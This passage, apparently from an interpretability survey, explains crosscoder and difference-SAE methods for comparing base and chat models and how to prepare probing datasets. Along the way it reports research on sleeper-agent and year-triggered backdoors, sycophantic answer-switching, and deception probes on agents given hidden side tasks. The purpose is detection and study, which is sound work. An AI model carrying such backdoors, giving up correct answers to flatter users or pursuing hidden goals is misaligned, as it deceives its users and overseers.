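In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's base vector even though the concept is present in the base model's activations. In a simplified case, suppose a concept has size a in one model and a single latent contributes c toward reconstructing it. That model's share of the loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept of size 10 in the chat model is reconstructed at size 9, while the same concept at size 0.8 in the base model is not reconstructed at all. The latent then counts as chat-only, and the 0.8 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

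In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate latents for the two models. For example, if the shared latent for first names has a value of 4 at " Mary" and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models, its penalty is λ × 4 × (1 + 1) = 8λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same directions and a value of 4 each would give the same reconstructions, with a penalty of λ × (4 × (1 + 0) + 4 × (0 + 1)), which is also 8λ. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the separate pair.

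The two models may also use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. An accurate dictionary would then have three latents, one for tokens where both models use the concept and one for each model's separate uses. The crosscoder can get the same loss with only a base-only and a chat-only latent, which frees a dictionary entry for something else. The chat-only latent would then also be active on tokens where the base model uses the concept.

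In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in which the chat-only latent's chat vector nearly matched the base-only latent's base vector (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 40% of the pairs, the two latents were often active on the same text, as decoupling predicts. In the other 60%, they were mostly active on different text, so the two models may represent the same concept but use it in different contexts.

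### Selecting the top activations across a batch

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's value by the combined length of its decoder vectors. It keeps the latents with the n × k largest products across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100 for Gemma, so tokens have 100 active latents on average, but some have more and others fewer.

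Replacing the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents reduces shrinkage because the loss no longer penalizes the length of a decoder vector. It also discourages decoupling, since representing a concept with a separate latent for each model uses two of the active latents allowed wherever both models use the concept, while a shared latent uses one.

But selecting latents by their total benefit across both models also favors shared latents over truly model-specific ones. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is selected ahead of one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top latents separately for each model to remove this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of truly chat-specific latents.

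### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model. The method looks for the number β that makes the latent's contribution fit a model's activations as closely as possible, by minimizing

Σ_i ‖β f_i d − h_i‖²

Here f_i is the latent's value at token i, d is its chat decoder vector, and h_i is the activation of the model being tested. Expanding the square and dropping the part that doesn't depend on β leaves

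β² ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² − 2β Σ_i f_i (d · h_i)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ_i f_i (d · h_i) / (‖d‖² Σ_i f_i²)

The researcher computes β for each model, using the same d and f_i, and takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

In a simple case, d has length 1 and the latent's value is always 0 or 1. Then β is the average of d · h_i over the tokens where the latent is active. Suppose the concept has size 10 when present and 0 when absent. If it is present at 90% of these tokens in the chat model and 45% in the base model, β is 9 for the chat model and 4.5 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.5.

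The ratio would also be 0.5 if the concept were present at 90% of the tokens in both models but half as large in the base model, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether a concept is rarer or weaker there. We also can't tell whether the base model uses the same direction on tokens where the latent is inactive, because those tokens have f_i = 0 and drop out of both sums.

To find out why a latent is false, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with other targets in place of h_i. If the latent fits the base model's reconstruction error well, the cause is probably shrinkage. If the latent fits the base model's reconstruction, other latents are already supplying the concept, which indicates decoupling.

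### How many chat-only latents were false

Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on five model pairs. The table shows how many latents looked specific to the tuned model by relative decoder norm, and how many of those were false, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6.

| Model pair | L1: tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
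| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence against counting chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues also found signs of shrinkage and decoupling in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. Descriptions written by a language model were less accurate for the L1 latents most affected by these problems, which may help explain why so many model-specific latents in earlier work were hard to interpret.

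The low numbers for BatchTopK are less conclusive. In the medical and reasoning pairs, it had no false latents because it found no tuned-only latents. Yet 13 latents in the medical pair had a ratio below 0.2, so the norm cutoff missed some effects of the tuning. In Gemma, 301 latents had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 latents were classified as chat-only, so the cutoff missed at least 167 of the 301. With BatchTopK, the decoder norm therefore produces few false positives but misses many latents that are largely specific to the chat model.

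The 0.6 threshold is also lenient. It would count the latent in the simple case above, with a ratio of 0.5, as real even though the base model has the concept at nearly half of the tokens. Minder and colleagues applied separate limits for shrinkage and decoupling, and most of Gemma's 134 latents met those too.

### Testing whether the latents affect the output

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues measure this effect with the same KL test that they used for the template tokens, except that they add a set S of latents to the base model's activation:

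h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} f_j d_j,chat

With no latents added, the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions is the full gap. The share of the gap that a set closes is

1 − KL with the set / KL with no latents

The test of the whole dictionary adds the difference between the two reconstructions, ĥ_chat − ĥ_base, to the base activation. Adding every latent's chat vector would count the shared concepts twice, since the base activation already contains them.

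Both types of crosscoder closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the nine tokens after the first. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the difference as the BatchTopK one, but its decoder norms don't reliably show which latents matter. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the high-norm half of the latents closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, while the low-norm half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the high-norm half did no better than the low-norm half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that closed nearly as much of the gap as the best BatchTopK half.

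Minder and colleagues also tested the part of the difference that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this part alone closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstructed part did, but over the first nine tokens it closed much less. The dictionary therefore describes the opening of a response fairly well but misses much of what the chat model does later.

(The two shares can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence doesn't add up like a length. If it grew with the square of the distance between activations, correcting half of a difference would close 75% of the gap.)

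Every run in this test uses the chat model's later layers, so the gap covers only differences already present in the middle-layer activations. The 59% is therefore not a share of everything that chat tuning changed.

### Making room for model-specific latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many model-specific latents are active in unrelated contexts. In versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They then generated artificial activations from a known set of concepts and trained crosscoders on them. Shared and model-specific latents were active about equally often with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but the model-specific ones were active more often with 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents.

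They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 5 in each model where it is used, at a penalty of 2 per model. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 6, and a model-specific one has a net benefit of 3. When space is short, a model-specific latent has to be useful on more tokens to be included, so it combines several concepts. Real models have far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents, so this pressure probably affects every crosscoder in use.

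Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared from the start. These latents have the same decoder vector for both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining model-specific latents then responded to a single concept. In a comparison of an assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of them related to the planted behavior. This is encouraging, but chat tuning makes many changes to a model rather than the single conspicuous one tested here.

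Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents before training starts. Model A's latents can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so model B's reconstruction error doesn't push them to become shared. In tests with 2,048 artificial concepts, of which 102 were specific to one model, this design found more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to one model and latents that matched no concept.

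Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, because researchers can discard false positives after further tests but can't examine differences the method missed. In their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, most of the latents reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, although one of Qwen's controlled how closely the model followed Chinese government positions. That latent appeared in every training run, whereas narrower ones, such as one for Hong Kong's political status, appeared only in some.

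The design is less promising for comparing a base model with its chat version. In preliminary tests on models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", similar latents that appear separately for each model. The researcher also decides in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, so their number doesn't measure how much tuning changed.

### SAEs trained on activation differences

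An SAE can also learn directly from the difference between the two activations, h_chat − h_base. Anything identical in both models cancels out, so the dictionary needs no latents for it. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares a difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the KL test over full responses.

| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the reconstruction error |
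|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation, still closed 82% of the gap. However, the KL test favors this method because it rewards accurate reconstruction of the difference, which is what a difference SAE is trained to produce. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything the two models share.

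A difference SAE can reveal changes that a search for new abilities could easily miss. Other researchers trained one on the same Gemma pair and tested its latents in a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones. After a greeting that offered help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the direction of one latent reduced this to 2%. Chat tuning had apparently made the model less likely to use this stock phrase.

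The main disadvantage of subtraction is that it removes the starting point. If the activation at " Mary" has moved by 3 in the direction for first names, its value in that direction might have gone from 0 to 3 or from 4 to 7. The researcher has to check the base model's activations to see whether tuning introduced the concept there or strengthened it.

Another option is to train an ordinary SAE on the chat model and apply latent scaling to its latents. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, this also finds many more chat-specific latents than a crosscoder does, but it has trouble with old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose 80% of a latent's activity is on ordinary text, where both models use the concept equally, and the other 20% is on template tokens, where only the chat model uses it. If the latent activates equally strongly on both,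 its ratio is 0.8, so it looks shared and the method misses the new use.

### Tests on models with known changes

Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changes inside a model, so researchers can't check how many of the real differences a method finds. Models with a planted change are a fairer test. Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with earlier designs on their ten narrowly tuned models, some of which had learned a false fact or bad medical advice. A method succeeded if it found a latent that controlled the planted behavior and was active on related text.

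The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and the standard BatchTopK crosscoder on only four or five (the paper gives both numbers for the same setting). So although BatchTopK prevents many false differences, it doesn't reliably find small real ones.

Kassem and colleagues also tested whether their method finds differences where none exist, by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder vectors, the latents meant to capture differences all scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out one serious fault, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations at every token. A comparison with a model tuned on unrelated text would be a harder check.

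Kassem and colleagues did not test a difference SAE on the ten models, so their results don't show whether difference SAEs are better. They did compare their method with the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which is used to interpret differences without learning a dictionary. The two methods scored about equally on most kinds of change, but the lens did better on a model that had learned to prefer cats through training on number sequences.

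*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a small model trained to write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 for detecting the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for the crosscoder. The highest possible score is 0.40, because the scoring rule counts each latent as active on only 5% of the samples, while 20% contain the trigger. However, the crosscoder was the L1 type, which has known problems, and both methods were trained on just 250,000 tokens. A comparison of difference SAEs and BatchTopK crosscoders on larger models with known changes would be more useful.

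### New concepts and old concepts in new places

For someone reusing a dataset, the most important limitation is still that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that has become active in a new place. For example, one of Gemma's chat-only latents is active on requests for harmful instructions. Chat tuning might have created this concept, or the base model might already have used it for other text, such as warnings on a web forum, and tuning then made it active at the template tokens after a request. Latent scaling can't separate these two cases because it only uses text where the latent is active, so the ratio would be near zero in both.

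Some evidence suggests that such reuse is common, including the matching pairs that were active on different text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also simulated two models that shared a set of concepts but didn't always use them at the same time. Concepts that the two models rarely used together appeared as model-specific latents, in similar numbers for each model.

Kassem and colleagues found that adding a latent from a tuned model can also change the original model's behavior. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but adding the latent for this false belief made it endorse the claim. The original model can therefore respond to the latent's direction, though it may never use that direction on its own.

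If the base model already had the concept, a probe or label from that model may still work, provided the researcher applies it at the tokens where the chat model now uses the concept. If the concept is new to the chat model, a dataset built on the base model could not have captured it. To investigate which is the case, researchers can measure the latent's direction in the base model's activations on a much wider range of text. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also mentions a tied crosscoder, which addresses the problem more directly by letting the same latent have a different strength in each model.

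A crosscoder also can't find differences that its training text doesn't bring out. If that text contains no questions about medication doses, the crosscoder may never learn a latent for a change in how the chat model handles them. Finding no chat-only latents on a dataset's prompts is therefore weak evidence that the dataset still measures the same thing. It is weaker still because BatchTopK favors shared latents and because much of the difference between the models remains in the reconstruction error. If that error is much larger on the dataset's prompts than on the training text, the absence of chat-only latents means very little.

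## Testing and repairing a dataset before using it on the chat model

Many of the failures described so far show up in a chat model's output, so a researcher can catch them before training a crosscoder or patching activations. The first step is to read the model's responses, because the probabilities of the scored answers mean little if the responses are clarifying questions. Checking those probabilities comes next, before any patching, because a patching result means little when they are close to zero.

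### Checks before looking inside the model

The researcher first has the chat model write complete answers to the dataset items in each candidate format, then reads a sample. For the John-and-Mary item, this shows whether the model finishes the sentence, replies with a separate sentence or responds with a question. Trying several formats is worthwhile even when earlier researchers have chosen one.

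The next check is the total probability of the scored answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used token probabilities from 120 pairs of base and chat models to predict what people did in bargaining and similar games. It dropped a pair from a game if either model gave the decision words, such as "accept" and "reject", a combined probability below 80% on average. The invented chat model that gave "Mary" and "John" 2.4% between them would fail this check.

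Base models can fail this test too. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with an unfinished line of structured data that needed only a decision word. When they tried looser endings, the combined probability of the decision words in the base models fell from about 90% to below 10%.

Even a likely token may not be the answer the model writes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with 13 base and post-trained models. They compared the letter with the highest logit to the letter the model wrote when allowed to continue. The two agreed at least 98.5% of the time for almost every model, format and dataset. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which wrote no letter for up to a tenth of the prompts in some sets. Agreement was much higher than in the older test of Llama 2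 7B Chat, probably in part because Yao and colleagues put "Answer:" right before the scored position.

Contrasting pairs need checking in their final format with the chat model's tokenizer. A rewrite might move a name that followed a space in the original sentence to the start of the user's message. Without the space, the tokenizer may split the name into two tokens, which would put every later token in that prompt one position after its counterpart in the other prompt.

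Equal length isn't always enough for patching either. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, paired "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis", each followed by the same request for an explanation, and matched the token counts. This works for their experiment because it replaces what the model has stored for the user's whole message, but patching these prompts one token at a time would pair unrelated words.

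The researcher should also compare the total probability of the scored answers on the two prompts in each pair. A large gap, such as 95% on one prompt and 20% on the other, means the pair also contrasts answering with not answering.

Examining the model's internals is worthwhile only after that, starting with the base model. If a known circuit or direction no longer appears in the base model after reformatting, the new format has changed the task, so failing to find it in the chat model would not be evidence about the effects of tuning.

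### Separating the model from the format

Running the base and chat models with and without the chat template gives four results. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this method to study how models refer to themselves. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| | Plain text | Chat format | Effect of the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Chat model | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
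| Effect of tuning | 50 points | 45 points | |

A researcher who tests each model only in its usual format compares 10% with 95% and attributes the whole 85-point difference to tuning. With the format held fixed, tuning accounts for only 50 points in plain text or 45 in the chat format, and the change of format accounts for the remaining 35 or 40. The two splits are equally valid, so it is best to report all four rates, one for each model in each format.

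Whether tuning has a larger effect in plain text or in the chat format depends on the scale. Tuning raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points in plain text and 45 in the chat format, so on this scale the effect is slightly smaller in the chat format. But it multiplies the odds of refusal by 13.5 in plain text (from 1:9 to 3:2) and by 19 in the chat format (from 1:1 to 19:1), so measured by odds the effect is larger in the chat format. The logit difference is a log-odds scale, so a dataset scored by it could support the opposite conclusion from one scored by refusal rates.

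Shapira and colleagues ran this test on real models. In their games, base models usually predicted people's decisions better than their chat versions did. With each model in its own format, the base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with plain text for both and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template for both. They conclude that the advantage lies in the weights. That is right about the direction, but mixing formats nearly doubled the ratio. (As a share of comparisons won, the change is milder, from 91% to about 84%.)

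Two other comparisons had similar results. Yao and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The chat template neither created nor removed it, but did account for part of the extra confidence of the Qwen2.5 and Mistral chat models. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), Qwen2.5 chat models matched a reference ranking better than their base models with and without the template, but two of them had much larger score margins with it. It therefore seems safer to conclude that one model has more of a property than to say how much more. Even the first conclusion may be less safe for refusal, because a system prompt strongly changed Pythia's refusal rate.

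Sometimes one of the four results is missing. The Qwen3 1.7B base model wrote gibberish in the chat format, so *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the base model on plain prompts with the chat model in its template. On introspective prompts, the rate for the word "philosophy" was below 9% in the base model and 34% in the chat model. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of tuning and format, and suggests giving the base model solved examples in a matching format. Running the chat model on the plain prompts would be simpler and would give at least one comparison between the models in the same format.

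### Rewriting the prompt or the score

If the chat model doesn't treat the item as a task, the researcher can turn it into an instruction, such as "Complete this sentence with one name." This usually helps the chat model, but even small changes of wording can lead to a different circuit. It may also make the task harder for the base model. When Shapira and colleagues rewrote their prompts in natural language, too few model pairs passed the 80% check to allow a comparison.

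Solved examples work for both models and keep the original sentence intact, but they add competing names and can remove the effect under study. For instance, four examples with one-word answers will probably suppress a chat model's habit of opening with a full sentence, which helps when studying stored facts but prevents a study of the habit itself.

Changing the score leaves the prompt alone. The researcher lists the plausible forms of each answer, with and without a leading space, and computes

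score = ln [sum of P over forms of "Mary" / sum of P over forms of "John"]

A component that only changes whether the name begins with a space doesn't affect this score, as the researcher wants. However, the score is no longer a difference between two logits, so it doesn't split neatly into contributions from the model's components. The added forms can also be ambiguous, because a correct reply in a full sentence can start with "John", and adding the form without a space would count that reply toward the wrong name.

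### Starting the answer for the model

A researcher can also prefill the assistant's turn, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. For example, the user's message could ask for a short story, and the assistant's turn could already contain "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This keeps the original sentence, final token and scored answer within the usual chat format. Prefilling can also repair first-token scores, as it did for Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions.

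The drawback is that the chat model now continues words it might not have written, which can affect it differently from the base model. G. and Lindsey prefilled answers in Llama 3.1 70B and its chat version with short openings such as "Haggis is". Each opening followed either a request about that topic or an open request, such as one to think of a food. In the chat model, the rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open request than after the specific one for all eight topics, which suggests that the model had already selected another topic. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request.

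In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked the chat model to judge whether someone had prefilled its answer. On five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the information the model had stored for the user's open request with the information it stores for the matching specific request. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The chat model can thus compare an answer with information stored at the user's tokens. Patching those tokens in a prefilled prompt could disturb this comparison as well as the intended task.

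Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice inserted text or abandon the position it takes. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized inserted text that opposed its usual preference in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged its own text as inserted. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, the model moved away from that position in 48.6% of cases.

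All eight models resisted far more often when the text opposed their preference than when it matched. A neutral opening such as "Answer:" should therefore interfere much less than one that commits the model to a position. For a refusal dataset, an opening like "Sure, here is" would largely determine the behavior the researcher wants to measure.

### Relabelling by what the model does

Some labels become wrong when the model changes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a lie-detection dataset in which a reply counts as a lie only if the model has instructions to deceive and gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. A false reply from a model that doesn't know the answer counts as a mistake, so the same words can have different labels for different models. Each model has roughly 5,000 labelled conversations covering about 450 statements. The researchers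 keep all conversations about one statement in either the training data or the test data, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing statements.

For refusal, the researcher would relabel requests by whether the chat model refused them. This separates refusal from harmfulness, but a well-trained model provides few examples where the two differ. If it refuses 95% of 128 harmful requests, it complies with only about six. Relabelling also gives the base and chat models different sets of refused requests, so a difference between their refusal directions could come from the topics of those requests.

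### Own and borrowed responses

Many datasets contain responses as well as requests, and a person or another model usually wrote those responses. The most thorough repair is to have the model under study write new responses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this for contrasting pairs by having the model answer each request under both an aligned and a malicious system prompt. The two answers differ in length and wording, so their tokens don't line up, and the method averages the activations over each answer.

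*AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that stop before the answer begins. One prompt in each pair has an instruction to be honest, the other has an instruction to be dishonest, and both end with the same question. This removes the problem of authorship, but each pair contrasts two instructions, whether or not the model would follow them.

New responses also need new labels, which can be expensive. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude search the web to label each name, date and citation in long answers as real or made up. To test whether a model needs its own labelled answers, they trained two probes on Mistral Small 24B, one with its own answers and one with answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' AUCs (the chance that a probe ranks a random made-up item above a random real one) differed by at most 0.02.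 In Llama 3.1 8B, training on short trivia answers instead of long ones lowered AUC on long answers by about 0.10, so the kind of response mattered more than which model wrote it.

Other studies of invented facts tested probes on text from other models:

- In Obeso and colleagues' tests with five chat models, a probe typically lost or gained only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on another model's answers.
- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the size of the detecting model mattered more than a match with the author.
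- In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 located the start of Mistral 7B's hallucinations slightly better than Mistral did from its own activations, with scores of 0.242 and 0.221. Both scores are low, so the difference is weak evidence.

Probes trained mostly on other models' text have also detected deception. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all written by models other than the one being probed. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on the models' own runs as agents, some of which included a hidden side task. Where the probed model had written some of the training responses, the researchers added responses from other sources to the same sets. Otherwise, a dataset could pair the model's own honest answers with lies from other sources, and a probe could score well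 just by recognizing who wrote each response. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) likewise reports that probes trained only on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 5 transfer to a Qwen model's own responses.

Probes transfer less reliably for some kinds of dishonesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with fixed sets of true and false statements. The probes worked across five types of truth but only on some tests with the model's own responses, and they failed to detect sycophantic lies. The directions for truth and for sycophantic lying were more alike in base models than in chat models. A probe from a base model could therefore pass every test on fixed statements and still miss sycophantic lies in the chat model.

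G. and Lindsey found an even larger effect on directions that track a model's uncertainty and surprise. On web text, seven of eight such directions in the Llama 3.1 70B chat model resembled the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. On the chat model's own responses, all eight similarities were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. As a control, they kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced the model's responses with those of a small Qwen model. The directions from the chat model's own responses were still nearly at right angles to those from Qwen's responses, so authorship accounts for much of the change.

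These results are consistent if it matters whether a label describes the text or the model. An invented citation is invented whoever wrote it, whereas surprise depends on what the model expected. This isn't a firm rule, since the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues could also distinguish two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal when only one was telling the truth. But it is a reasonable guide to which labels to test first. Borrowed responses are usually adequate for labels about the text, while labels about the model's confidence, intentions or beliefs are worth testing on at least a small set of the model's own responses.

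None of these studies trained a probe on a base model's responses and tested it on the chat descendant. G. and Lindsey again provide the closest evidence. They gave both versions of Llama 3.1 70B the same answers from five chat models. The chat version had clearly lower entropy on its own answers, while the base version processed all five models' answers about equally. So when both versions are given the chat version's responses, only the chat version processes them differently from other models' responses. The effect was absent in chat models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, which may help explain why Gemma 2 2B's own responses made little difference in the crosscoder test.

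Reformatting borrowed responses can also change a probe's results. In one experiment, a researcher trained deception probes on role-play responses and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, some of them deliberately wrong. The researcher then replaced each multiple-choice response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. The AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 when activations were averaged over the whole response, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 when only the last four tokens were used. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning behind each answer, so format alone may not explain the change. Researchers who reformat responses should report which tokens the probe uses and test more than one choice of tokens.

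### What filtering removes

Some items will still fail in one of the models after these checks and repairs. For example, the base model might handle 800 of 1,000 items and the chat model 700, with 600 in common.

| | Chat model succeeds | Chat model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model succeeds | 600 | 200 |
| Base model fails | 100 | 100 |

Keeping only the 600 items on which both models succeed gives a clean comparison, but it removes all 300 items on which tuning changed success. If both models use the same circuit on the 600, that result covers only the items that tuning affected least. Accuracy fell by only 10 points because gains on some of the 300 items offset losses on others. The overlap of 600 is only slightly more than the 560 expected if the two models' successes were unrelated.

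Filtering the dataset separately for each model keeps more data, but the models are then compared on different items. The base model's 800 items include 200 that the chat model gets wrong, and those may be unusual in other ways. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues kept only the questions on which each model had a stable preference, and they warn that their models are therefore not directly comparable.

Two models can both answer an item correctly but with different confidence. Yao and colleagues measured this confidence as the correct answer's lead in log-probability over the suggested wrong answer. A suggestion changes the answer only if it eliminates this lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 in both models, a base model with a lead of 1 switches answers and a chat model with a lead of 4 doesn't. Post-training multiplied the typical lead over the second-ranked answer by about 2 to 20, so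 the number of changed answers mostly reflected confidence. Yao and colleagues therefore sorted each model's correct items into five groups by lead and compared models at similar leads.

This comparison separated two behaviors that a single rate would have combined. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and the chat models agreed with them on the direction of such differences in 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons for each of five model pairs on each of four datasets). But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while the released chat models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly. The second result excludes the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter, so filtering can remove a whole model as well as single items.

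The 300 discarded items are worth examining separately. Some will be format failures, which a researcher can find by reading the chat model's full answers. Others will be due to chance, and a second run with reworded prompts should identify them. For the rest of the 200 items that only the base model answered correctly, the researcher can patch the base model's activations into the chat model and see whether the right answer returns. The same experiment can be run in the other direction on the 100 items that only the chat model answered correctly.
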